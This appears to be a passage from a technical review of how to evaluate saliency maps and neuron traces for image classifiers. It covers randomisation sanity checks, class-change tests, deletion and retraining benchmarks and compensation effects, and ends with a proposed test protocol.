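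They used four measures of similarity, including rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance. To see what a low score looks like, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average score on each measure was within 0.002 of zero.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the weights did. Adebayo and colleagues overstated how little guided backpropagation's maps changed, reporting that they stayed the same however much of the network was randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf repeated the test for *When Explanations Lie* and confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided maps identical when the early layers were randomised. In their own test, the guided map still stayed the same when they randomised the last layer, which produces the class scores.

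For gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had been randomised, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, and even a random gradient leaves a noisy copy of the image. The rank correlation ignoring signs stayed high, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that LRP also showed the bird after several blocks had been randomised, while a modified version removed much of it.

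Adebayo and colleagues also tested the maps by shuffling the labels of the training images instead of randomising the weights. They trained networks until they predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. Its guided backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still gave positive values to most of the digit.

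One example used a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Randomising all the network's weights left its guided backpropagation map virtually unchanged. A doctor might well have found the map from the randomised network convincing.

Several of the maps looked like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. Adebayo and colleagues explain this using a network with one filter, followed by ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which surrounding neurons are active. In an evenly coloured area, the same neurons are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the set of active neurons changes, so the edge shows up on the map even if the filter is random.

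### How guided backpropagation recovers the image

Nie and colleagues proved a stronger result for a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer, whose weights are all drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the network has enough filters, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class the user asks about.

To see why, picture a patch of two pixels as an arrow pointing right, and suppose eight filters of equal length point in eight evenly spaced directions. ReLU leaves only the filters that point broadly the same way as the patch, which are right, up-right and down-right. If we add these three, their upward and downward parts cancel, and the sum points right, like the patch.

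The weights from the neurons to the class can turn the result away from the patch. Suppose they are 1 for the filter pointing right, −1 for up-right and 1 for down-right. The gradient multiplies each filter by its weight and adds them up, which gives a direction 55 degrees away from the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the filter with the negative weight, and its result is only 22.5 degrees off. With many filters, the ones guided backpropagation keeps are spread evenly around the patch, so its error nearly disappears. The gradient gets no closer to the patch, because about half of the weights are negative and the filters largely cancel, leaving noise.

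The number of filters needed depends on the size of the patch. A three-by-three filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand such filters are enough for an error below 0.1. Recovery is much harder in a fully connected layer, because each neuron takes in the whole image. In their experiments, a convolutional layer with 64 filters reproduced a picture of a cat more clearly than a fully connected layer with 70,000 neurons.

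Deconvolution also drops negative signals, but it passes positive ones back through inactive neurons too. In a random network without pooling, it therefore includes the filters that point away from the patch, and its map is noise. With max pooling, the switch leads back to the largest activation in the window, which is usually positive, so the signal returns mainly to active neurons and deconvolution starts to recover the image as well. A switch can still lead to an inactive neuron if the whole window was inactive, and an active neuron gets no signal if its neighbour was stronger. Nie and colleagues suspect that these errors cause the texture-like patterns in deconvolution maps.

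In a trained network, the guided map is only a partial copy of the image. Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers and randomised its fully connected layers, and the guided map stayed almost the same as in the fully trained network. When they trained fewer convolutional layers, more of the background remained in the map. So the map depends on training, but mainly on the features the convolutional layers pass on, and hardly on how the fully connected layers turn those features into a label.

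They also ran a class-change test on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they picked two classes at random and measured the distance between the two classes' maps. The distance was much larger for gradient maps than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution maps, both in the trained VGG-16 and in one with random weights.

### Why the later layers stop mattering

Sixt and colleagues describe a different reason why Excitation Backprop loses information about the class. At each layer, the program multiplies the signal by a matrix of non-negative shares. Multiplying by many such matrices makes all starting signals alike.

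This begins to happen even in the small network. The signals for A and B start at different output neurons, so their cosine similarity is 0. At the three neurons below, the signals are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.4), and their similarity is 0.69. It rises to 0.79 at the pixels. The gradients for A and B, which keep their negative values, have a similarity of 0.20 at the same three neurons and −0.20 at the pixels.

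If we add arrows using only non-negative weights, the sum points in a direction between theirs. Each layer forms such sums from the sums of the layer above, so the range of possible directions narrows with every step. In the limit, all signals point the same way and differ only in length. Changing the class would then only make the whole map brighter or darker, and scaling the map for display removes that difference.

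Sixt and colleagues prove this for an infinite, convergent sequence of non-negative matrices whose limit has no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so the proof alone doesn't show how far their signals converge. Convolutional layers also slow convergence because neurons far apart in the image share no inputs, whereas a fully connected layer feeds every input to every neuron.

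They therefore measured the convergence in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network for small photographs, using 200 validation images. They sent pairs of random signals back through each network and recorded how similar the signals became. For nearly all the methods that modify the backward pass, the similarity reached at least 0.99. For the rule used by Excitation Backprop and one variant of LRP, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even in the six-layer network.

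The finished maps showed this too. Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class using structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example, they used VGG-16 to make maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same photograph, again with the rule that Excitation Backprop uses. The maps looked the same. When they were scaled to between 0 and 1, the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.000371.

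Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and RectGrad also failed these tests, although the theorem doesn't cover them because they drop negative signals rather than negative weights. DeepLIFT was the only modified method that passed. It compares the activations for an image with those for a reference, such as a blurred copy. It keeps positive and negative evidence separate but lets each turn into the other when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged like the rest.

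The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop also introduces negative values, but only at the last layer. Sixt and colleagues agree that it responds more to the class, but point out that all the layers below still use the ordinary sharing rule, and that adding more fully connected layers would make the maps insensitive again. Excitation Backprop normally stops at an intermediate layer, which avoids some of the mixing. In VGG-16, however, by then the signal has already passed through the fully connected layers, where the mixing is fastest.

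### How much a failed test proves

A map may stay the same when the weights are randomized because the image contains only one thing to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this is a problem with images of handwritten digits, which contain nothing but the digit. A trained network should use the digit, and a random network has nothing else to respond to, so the two maps can look alike even if the method works perfectly. Most ImageNet photographs also show one object near the centre.

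They designed tasks in which the correct map differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, they erased the lower half of some digits and trained a network to detect which ones were incomplete. In another, they put two photographs side by side, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and the other from a second group that included baboon. The label always came from the first group, so the network had to learn to ignore the photograph from the second. The trained network was right about 77% of the time. For an espresso beside a baboon, its guided backpropagation map marked only the espresso, while the map from a random network marked both. Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test on these tasks, as the plain gradient did.

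Yona and Greenfeld judged this from example images. The result also fits Nie and colleagues' explanation, because a network trained to ignore baboons can filter them out in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation shows what those layers let through. The result shows that a method can fail the test on one task and pass it on another, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to tell good methods from bad ones. It doesn't show whether the map changes when the user asks the same network about a different class.

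Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start with conflicting results from two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP do badly on tests that randomise the network's weights. But when the researchers blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the network's output fell faster when the scores came from these methods than when they came from gradient maps, so these methods do seem to find pixels that matter to the output.

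The randomisation test gives noisy maps high scores. A program that outputs random dots gets an almost perfect score, since any two of its maps are unrelated. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which may be partly why they pass.

Randomising the top of a network also changes less than it seems to. Suppose the neurons just below the random layers form two groups of equal size, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By a formula that Binder and colleagues derive, if the strong group's total contribution to a neuron above is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it under random weights at most about 3% of the time. If there are a hundred times as many weak neurons as strong ones, the figure rises to 25%. Places with strong activations therefore tend to dominate the output before and after randomisation, and a correct map should show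 them both times.

Skip connections have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP map hardly changed either, as expected when the scores change so little. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank methods by the size of the effect. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps change a lot when the weights are randomised, and takes this as a sign that they show what the model sees. By Binder and colleagues' argument, this result shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

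Zheng and colleagues suggest reading a map from guided backpropagation, RectGrad or LRP as a picture of the input information that the network used, rather than as a list of scores for the pixels. All three methods drop negative values at each layer, so what remains points toward the input, as in the example with the arrows. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a single hidden layer with random weights spread evenly in all directions, and argue that it continues from layer to layer. Randomising the top layers doesn't interrupt this process, so on this reading the map should stay the same.

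They tested their account against three older ones. Nie and colleagues' theorem assumes normally distributed weights, but in a random VGG-16 the maps matched the image about as well with another distribution that also spread the weights evenly in all directions. They matched it much less well with a distribution that spread the weights unevenly. To challenge the convergence theory of Sixt and colleagues, they deleted most of the weights in VGG-16's top layers instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in a fully connected layer. The maps lost much of their content, whereas they interpret the theory as predicting no change. This doesn't cleanly refute the theory, because such severe pruning can leave neurons without any positive inputs, a case its theorem excludes.

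Their experiment on the size of activations, which challenges Binder and colleagues, is more convincing. They compared maps started from the strongest 10% of a layer's active neurons with maps started from the weakest 10%. The two sets of maps differed in how closely they matched the image for low layers but not for high layers, so strong activations can't fully explain why the maps resist randomisation.

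Zheng and colleagues also traced what image information remained at different depths of the network by starting from the activations at each depth. In a photograph of a magnifying glass that VGG-16 labelled "tub", the colours and background faded from layer to layer while a drain and a human figure became more prominent. Such maps may help a user find where an error arose. But if the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" are the same, they don't explain why the network ranked one class above the other, whether we treat them as sets of scores or as pictures of the information used.

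### What to expect from a hard trace

None of these studies tested a trace that keeps only the winning neurons, and Mopuri and colleagues report no randomisation test of *CNN Fixations*. We infer the probable result below from the published rules, but nobody seems to have measured it.

In VGG-16's fully connected layers, *CNN Fixations* keeps every active neuron that has a positive weight to at least one winner in the layer above. Suppose that half of the weights are positive and their signs are independent. The first step starts from a single winner, the class score, so it keeps about half of the active neurons. If that leaves just ten winners, an active neuron in the next layer down drops out only if all ten of its weights to them are negative. The probability of this is 1 in 1,024, and with a hundred winners it is practically zero.

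VGG-16 has three fully connected layers, so this happens twice before the trace reaches the 7 by 7 grid. The trace would then contain nearly all the active neurons in the grid, whichever class it started from. Choosing another class or randomising these three layers would hardly move the dots. The signs in a trained network aren't independent, so the real maps may depend more on the class than this estimate suggests.

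GoogLeNet, ResNet-101 and DenseNet-121 have only one fully connected layer, where the class directly determines which channels the trace keeps. The dots should therefore change more when the class changes. If this reasoning is right, the method would do worse on the class-change test with VGG-16 than with ResNet-101.

Randomising the convolutional layers would have a larger effect, because it changes which neurons in the 7 by 7 grid are active. But if a neuron stays on the trace, its dot can move only within its block of 32 by 32 pixels.

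A trace with one winner per step would change more often, but not always. In the small network, the first and third neurons both lead to pixel 1, and only the second leads to pixel 3. If we replace the weights to class A with random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero, the second neuron makes the largest contribution about 36% of the time. In the other 64% of cases, the trace still ends at pixel 1, even though we have erased what the top layer learned about class A.

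The closest thing to a test comes from research on altered images. Qiu and colleagues traced each image by keeping just enough contributions to reach a set share of each winning neuron's value. They then merged the traces of all correctly classified training images of a class into one class path. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the paths of two classes shared about half of their connections. The path for the digit 1 overlapped with the others by only 35% on average. The paths for 5 and 8, which look alike, overlapped by 60%.

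In *Ptolemy*, Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) found that the paths for ten ImageNet classes overlapped by an average of 36.2% in AlexNet and 37.6% in ResNet-50. In ResNet-18, trained on a collection with only ten classes, the average was 61.2%. They conclude that the paths are distinctive. But each class's path comes from different images, and a photograph of a bus activates different neurons from a photograph of a cat even if the trace ignores the class. Testing whether the trace depends on the class therefore requires tracing two classes through the same image.

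Qiu and colleagues came close to this check by also starting traces from the second most likely class. In adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to change the label, the second most likely class is often the original one. The trace from this class matched that class's path better than in ordinary images, so the starting class does affect which connections the trace follows. However, most of the useful information was near the output. For nearly all types of attack on AlexNet, tracing below the three fully connected layers didn't improve the detection of altered images. Traces from different classes can therefore differ near the output and still end at the same pixels.

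Competition between neurons doesn't by itself make a method fail the randomisation test. *Reproduction of Lateral Inhibition-Inspired Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) describes such a test on a method in which neurons inhibit their neighbours. The maps moved further from the original as more layers were randomised. However, that method doesn't trace neurons back to the image, and the maps were compared by eye.

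### When the label changes and the map does not

Mopuri and colleagues ran one experiment that amounts to a class-change test. They used DeepFool, a program that makes tiny changes to an image until the network gives it a different label. VGG-16's labels for two sample photographs changed, but the traced dots stayed on the object. The maps from gradient-based methods such as Grad-CAM changed. Mopuri and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to adversarial noise.

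Nie and colleagues observed something similar but drew the opposite conclusion. They altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the maps from guided backpropagation and deconvolution stayed almost the same. The researchers took this as further evidence that these two methods copy the image and don't explain the decision.

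The right conclusion depends on what the map is for. A map that doesn't change under an attack is useful for finding the object. But if the map for "busby" looks just like the one for "panda", it doesn't explain why the network chose the new label. It may even mislead the user by suggesting that the object supports the wrong label in the same way as it supported the right one.

An unchanged map could still be correct. The attack may have altered the pixels of the panda itself, so that the network classifies the same fur as part of a hat. Both labels would then depend on the same region, and any accurate map of positions would mark it for both. Mopuri and colleagues' misclassified photographs are some evidence that their dots do follow the label, since the dots for "loafer" and "macaque" lay on those objects in pictures of several objects. But Mopuri and colleagues don't show the dots for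 the official label in the same pictures. The loafer may have caused the strongest activations, in which case the dots would have marked it for any label.

The neurons on a trace can also change while the dots stay where they are, so the map can look the same even though the network used different features. In AlexNet, all the attacks that Qiu and colleagues tested, including DeepFool, made the traces less like the class path of the predicted label. The difference was largest where the convolutional layers meet the fully connected ones. *CNN Fixations* gets its positions there, but a trace can switch to another channel at that point without changing position.

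Comparing the neurons isn't a reliable check either. Qiu and colleagues could separate altered images from ordinary ones fairly well, scoring 0.85 to 0.86 for AlexNet (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that their method does poorly on images unlike the training data and fails on meaningless patterns that the network confidently labels as objects. When the network gives such an image about the same probability as a normal one, the extracted path is the same.

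Mopuri and colleagues traced the original label in the original image and the new label in the altered image, so the label and the image changed together. Also tracing the new label in the original image and the original label in the altered one would mostly separate the two effects. If both labels give the same dots in the same image, the dots depend on the image and not the label.

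## Checking whether the marked neurons and pixels drive the output

A map can change with the weights and the class and still mark the wrong pixels. We can test the map directly by altering the marked neurons or pixels and measuring how the class score changes. If the output depends on them, removing them should lower the score more than removing others.

In the small network, we can remove a pixel by setting it to 0.

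| Pixel set to 0 | Score for A | Score for B | Probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7 | 3.5 | 97% |
| Pixel 1 | 6 | −2.5 | 99.98% |
| Pixel 2 | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| Pixel 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 8% |

The trace with one winner per step marks pixel 1, the least important of the three by this test. Removing a randomly chosen pixel would lower the score for A by 2.7 on average, so the trace does worse than chance. Removing pixel 1 raises the probability of A, because the score for B falls by 6. Which pixel matters most also depends on the measure, since pixel 2 has the largest effect on the score for A but pixel 3 has the largest effect on its probability.

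We can test the neurons in the same way. Setting the first neuron to 0 lowers the score for A by 6, more than setting either of the others to 0, so the first step of the trace was right. The second step was wrong because pixel 1 also feeds the third neuron, which lowers the score for A.

### Deletion and insertion curves

If a map ranks the pixels, a program can remove them one step at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plot the class probability after each step as a deletion curve. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so the area under the curve should be small. An insertion curve starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a large area is better.

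We can compare two rankings using the score for A instead of the probability. Gradient times input ranks pixel 2 first, then 3, then 1. Removing the pixels in that order takes the score from 7 to 3, 0 and 0, an average of 2.5. If we start with pixel 1, the score goes from 7 to 6, 3 and 0, an average of 4. Pixel 1 also does badly at insertion. On a blank image, pixel 1 alone gives a score of 0, because the third neuron cancels what the first one adds, while pixel 2 alone gives 3.

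*CNN Fixations* marks pixels with equal dots, so we can't rank the pixels without blurring the dots, and the ranking would then depend partly on the width of the blur. It's simpler to run two tests, one that removes all the marked pixels and one that keeps only those pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists these two measures as comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They can disagree when, for example, either of a dog's eyes is enough for the label. Removing one eye then changes the output little, although that eye alone could support the label.

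### What to put in place of a removed pixel

A network needs a number at every position, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with another. In the small network, we could use the average pixel value, 2, instead of 0. Replacing pixel 1 then changes nothing, because its value is already 2. Replacing pixel 3 lowers the score for A by 1, and replacing pixel 2 raises it by 4. Pixel 2 now looks like evidence against A, although it was the strongest support for A when we used zeros.

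In photographs, replacing pixels with a constant value also leaves holes unlike anything in the training images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the label, but the original network couldn't use it in such unusual images.

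The choice of replacement can also change which method scores best. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared maps for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. When patches were replaced with a black far outside the normal range, a random order gave a deletion area of 0.355 and the best map 0.346. The HiResCAM map did slightly worse than random. When patches were instead excluded from the transformer's attention, random order scored 0.512, the best maps 0.336 and HiResCAM 0.417. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to more accurate classifiers. Black patches could distort results for other networks too, especially convolutional ones, which have no attention step from which to exclude a patch.

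In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe ROAD ("remove and debias"), a method for convolutional networks. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and diagonal ones 1/12. If neighbours are missing too, the program solves the equations for all the missing pixels together.

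Eight kinds of map were tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A map that finds the important pixels should do well whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first. When the removed pixels were replaced with a constant value, the two orders ranked the maps in unrelated ways (rank correlation 0.01). When they were replaced with an average of their neighbours, the correlation rose to 0.58. But filling in a whole dog from the surrounding lawn still produces a smooth green patch unlike anything in a real photograph. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) therefore repeats its deletion and insertion tests with two kinds of replacement.

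### Moving parts of the road

Bojarski and colleagues tested whether VisualBackProp, which multiplies averaged channels from layer to layer, marks what controls the steering network PilotNet. They moved parts of the image to avoid creating blank patches. They selected every pixel where the map exceeded a threshold, then widened these regions by 30 pixels, a width chosen by experiment, to allow for the growth of receptive fields.

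They then shifted the marked regions, the rest of the image, or the whole image sideways by various distances. For each distance, they took the median steering output over 200 images. Shifting the marked regions changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image, and the change grew in proportion to the distance. Shifting the rest had a much smaller effect.

This is good evidence that the steering depends mainly on something inside the widened regions, but weaker evidence for the map, because the widening added pixels the map had not marked. Lane markings, cars and the edge of the road also contain most of the visible structure. Shifting plain asphalt hardly changes the image, so any method that marks edges might pass this test. Bojarski and colleagues report no comparison with an edge detector whose regions they widened by the same amount.

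The design is also hard to transfer to a classifier. Moving a lane marking to the left changes the correct steering angle, but a network that relies entirely on a dog to label an image should keep its label when the dog moves, because the correct label stays the same.

### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues deal with unusual images by training new networks on them. In their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), they replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then train networks from scratch at each level. If the map ranked the informative pixels highest, the new networks should be much less accurate.

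The researchers trained five networks for each setting and compared the maps with a random ranking and an edge detector. Gradient maps, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than the random ranking. (Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that brighten from black to the original.) Two methods that combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image did far better than the random ranking.

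However, a retrained network may rely on different evidence. Suppose the original network recognises dogs by the lawn, and a correct map marks the lawn. After we remove the lawn from all the images, a new network can learn to recognise the dogs themselves and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the correct map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining changes the network and that redundant evidence is a problem, but argue that a drop in accuracy is still a good sign that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't drop, the cause is less clear. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR measures which inputs matter to a model's accuracy, while a deletion test can examine a single prediction.

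The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, as when a dog-shaped hole shows that the image contained a dog. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks, which record which pixels a map would remove. On CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with some maps, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A map that outlines the object precisely can therefore get a poor ROAR score because its mask reveals the class.

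ROAR also favours maps with large connected areas. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs without using any map. The retrained network was 71% accurate when the removed pixels were scattered, but 28% accurate when they formed one random rectangle. A rectangle can hide the whole bird, whereas scattered pixels leave parts of every feature visible.

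Song and colleagues then slightly blurred the maps from several methods before the test. Blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. The blur uses neither the image nor the network, so it can't add information about what the network does.

They also give an example in which a useless map scores better than an informative one. Suppose an image has two pixels and the first alone determines the class. The informative map marks whichever pixel the network uses. If we replace it with a map that always marks pixel 1, we learn nothing about the network. But removing pixel 1 from every image removes all information about the class, so the useless map gets the best possible score.

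This bias matters for traces because their output is scattered dots. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) notes the same difficulty with its own grainy maps, which leave parts of the features for the retrained network to use. Blurring the dots would probably raise a trace's score without improving the trace.

### Why an unchanged output does not prove a path

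A trace also implies that particular neurons mattered. One way to test this is to switch off all the other neurons and see whether the output stays the same. Some methods use this test to select the neurons. They prune the network for one image, removing as many neurons as possible while preserving the output.

The small network shows how this test can mislead. *CNN Fixations* keeps the first two neurons and marks pixels 1 and 2. If we set pixel 3 and the third neuron to 0, the first neuron's activation stays at 3 and the second's falls to 1. The score for A is 3×2 + 1×1 = 7, the same as before, so the trace passes the test perfectly. But removing pixel 3 from the full network lowers the score by 3. The test hides this drop because it also removes the third neuron, which was subtracting 3.

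Pruning can also activate neurons that were inactive. If we remove pixel 3 from the small network, the fourth neuron, with the filter (2, −1) at the right position, now has an activation of 2×1 − 0 = 2. If its weight to A is 1.5, it adds 3 to the score, exactly offsetting the loss from removing the pixel. A pruning program could therefore discard pixel 3 and keep the fourth neuron, even though it had no part in the original prediction.

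In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) selected 10% of the neurons in VGG-16 for each of 1,000 ImageNet images and checked how many had been inactive in the original forward pass.

One method, greedy pruning, repeatedly removes the active neuron with the smallest estimated effect on the output. It leaves inactive neurons in place so that some can become active as others are removed. About 69% of the neurons it selected had originally been inactive. Another method, distillation guided routing, gives each neuron an adjustable gate and searches for gate values that preserve the output while closing as many gates as possible. When all the gates started at 1, about 8% of the selected neurons had originally been inactive. When the gates started at random values, the selection differed more from the originally active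 neurons.

Khakzar and colleagues designed greedy pruning to fail, so we can't use the 69% to estimate how often pruning goes wrong in practice. But it shows how wrong a selection can be while the output stays the same. The 8% comes from a method other researchers had proposed for finding critical paths, and even that method's result depended on how the search started.

### Selecting neurons by their effect

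Khakzar and colleagues propose selecting the neurons with the largest estimated effect on the output in the intact network. The simpler of their two estimates multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that neuron and ignores the sign. The other uses integrated gradients, averaging the gradient over 50 steps as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. Unlike a layer-by-layer trace, both methods rank all the neurons in the network together, so some layers can have more selected neurons than others.

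Both rules give an inactive neuron a score of zero, so the share of originally inactive neurons in the selection is zero by design. This rules out one error but doesn't show that the selection is right.

Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that maximised the output while only the selected neurons could respond. In an example with a photograph of figs, they kept 2% of the neurons. When they selected neurons by effect, the generated images contained figs. Most of the pruned selections produced something like noise, but routing with all gates initially at 1 did better.

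The program then uses the selected neurons to draw a map called the pathway gradient. It fixes every other neuron at its current activation and computes the gradient of the output through the selected ones. In the small network, the three neurons' effects on class A are 6, 4 and 3, ignoring signs. Keeping the first two neurons and fixing the third at 3 gives pixels 1, 2 and 3 the values 2, 3 and 1, whereas the ordinary gradient gives them 0, 4 and 1. Pixel 1 now ranks above pixel 3, although removing pixel 3 has three times the effect of removing pixel 1. The third neuron would have cancelled pixel 1's support for class A, but it no longer responds to that pixel once it is fixed.

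Khakzar and colleagues prove that the network with fixed neurons is linear in some region around the image, so the gradient is constant there. The proof doesn't establish how large that region is. In the small network, fixing the third neuron removes one limit on the region's size, because the ordinary gradient changes when pixel 1 falls to 0.5 and this neuron switches off.

They tested the maps by removing pixels and by retraining. In the pixel-removal test, they started with the least important pixels and measured how much the output changed. The table gives the area under each curve, and lower is better in every column. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs.

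| Map | Pixel removal, ImageNet | Retraining, CIFAR-10 | Retraining, Birdsnap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.044 | 0.702 | 0.243 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, activation times gradient | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, integrated gradients | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
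| The same map after smoothing | 0.009 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

The pathway gradient performs much better than the ordinary gradient but about as well as Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map without selecting neurons. The smoothed version scores best in the retraining tests, but Khakzar and colleagues themselves suspected that these tests favor smooth maps, and Song and colleagues' results support that suspicion. The gain from smoothing is therefore not evidence that the method found better neurons.

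They conclude that the results also validate the selected neurons. This argument is indirect, because both tests removed pixels and left all the neurons in place. Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) tested the neurons directly in *NPC*. They used LRP to find the most relevant neurons in each layer and masked their outputs, which changed 98.9% of the predictions on average. To judge this figure, we need to know how many predictions change when we mask the same number of other active neurons. The experiments with neuron paths in vision transformers included this kind of comparison, using the most active neurons.

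### When other neurons compensate

Even if a test uses active neurons and realistic images, the network may produce the same output in another way after we remove something. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. To provoke it, they wrote a program that optimises a map directly for its insertion score. On ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, its maps reached an insertion area of 0.729, compared with 0.453 for Grad-CAM. When they gave the program an entirely black image, it still found a mask that made VGG-16 predict the requested class in 94.7% of cases, because the mask itself created the pattern that the network responded to.

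They then tested whether the insertion score depended on the channels behind the original prediction. In the last convolutional block, they switched off channels one by one, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. When they repeated the insertion test with these channels off, 12 existing and new methods kept 36 to 42% of their score. The optimised maps kept 79%, so most of their score came from other channels. Switching off the same number of random channels left about 99.5% of the score.

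A trace isn't optimised for the insertion score, so its score is less likely to be inflated in this way. The experiment still shows that a high score can come from features the original prediction didn't use. Zhang and McMillan point out that setting channels to zero can itself create unnatural activations. They use the remaining share to compare methods and give no threshold for calling a map faithful. They also think more realistic replacements, such as ROAD's, might reduce rerouting.

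Research on language models offers two accounts of what happens after a component is removed. One is that backup components take over. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which are units that pass information between words. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studies eight of them that are known backups. Removing heads one at a time from the intact model barely distinguished the backups from other heads, with a score of 0.60 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Measuring how much each head's importance grew after three primary heads were removed raised the score to 0.94. A test that removes one component at a time can therefore miss components that matter once another is gone.

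In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of what looks like compensation already exists before anything is removed. In four language models, they weakened the signal from one or two important neurons by varying amounts and measured the effect on true-or-false answers. Of 81 components further along, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the important neurons in the intact model. Their opposition weakened along with the signal, so the answer changed less than the lost signal alone would suggest.

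In the small network, the third neuron similarly counteracts the first. When we remove pixel 1, the score for A loses 4 through the first neuron and regains 3 because the third switches off, without any other neuron taking over. The net drop of 1 correctly measures the effect of removing the pixel, so it is the relevant number for a user deciding which pixel to change. When a user wants to know how the network computed the score, though, the net drop can hide both how strongly the pixel supported A through the first neuron and how strongly it opposed A through the third.

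Ahmad and colleagues studied individual directions in language models, so we don't know how common such counterweights are in image classifiers. Their experiment still suggests that it is useful to weaken a neuron in several steps instead of only switching it off. A gradual response points to an influence that was already there, while a sudden one suggests that another neuron has switched on or off.

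### A test protocol for a trace

Someone judging a trace can combine these tests on a few hundred images that played no part in choosing its settings:

1. Save the winners in every layer and the original dots, before any blurring or removal of isolated dots. Count the winners with an activation of zero.
2. Run the class-change test with the predicted class and its closest rival. Dots that fail it can't explain the choice between the two, however well they do in the remaining tests.
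3. Remove the marked pixels and record both the class score and its lead over the closest rival. As a control, move the whole pattern of dots to another part of the image, so that the number and arrangement of the removed pixels stay the same. Make a second comparison with an equal number of pixels from an edge detector.
4. Keep only the marked pixels and remove the rest, with the same controls. Repeat this step and the previous one with a second kind of replacement, for example the neighbour average after the average colour. Distrust any result that reverses.
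5. Choose one layer and weaken its winners in steps until they reach zero. Do the same to an equal number of other neurons with similar activations. Check whether neurons that were inactive in the original image become active.
6. Leave the winners off and run the trace again. Then switch off the new winners too. If the score falls much further than it does when only the new winners are off, the first trace probably missed a backup.
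7. Report the results for all the images, including the failures, along with the share of each image that the dots cover. If removing the marked pixels lowers the score no more than the controls do, don't use the dots to explain the label.
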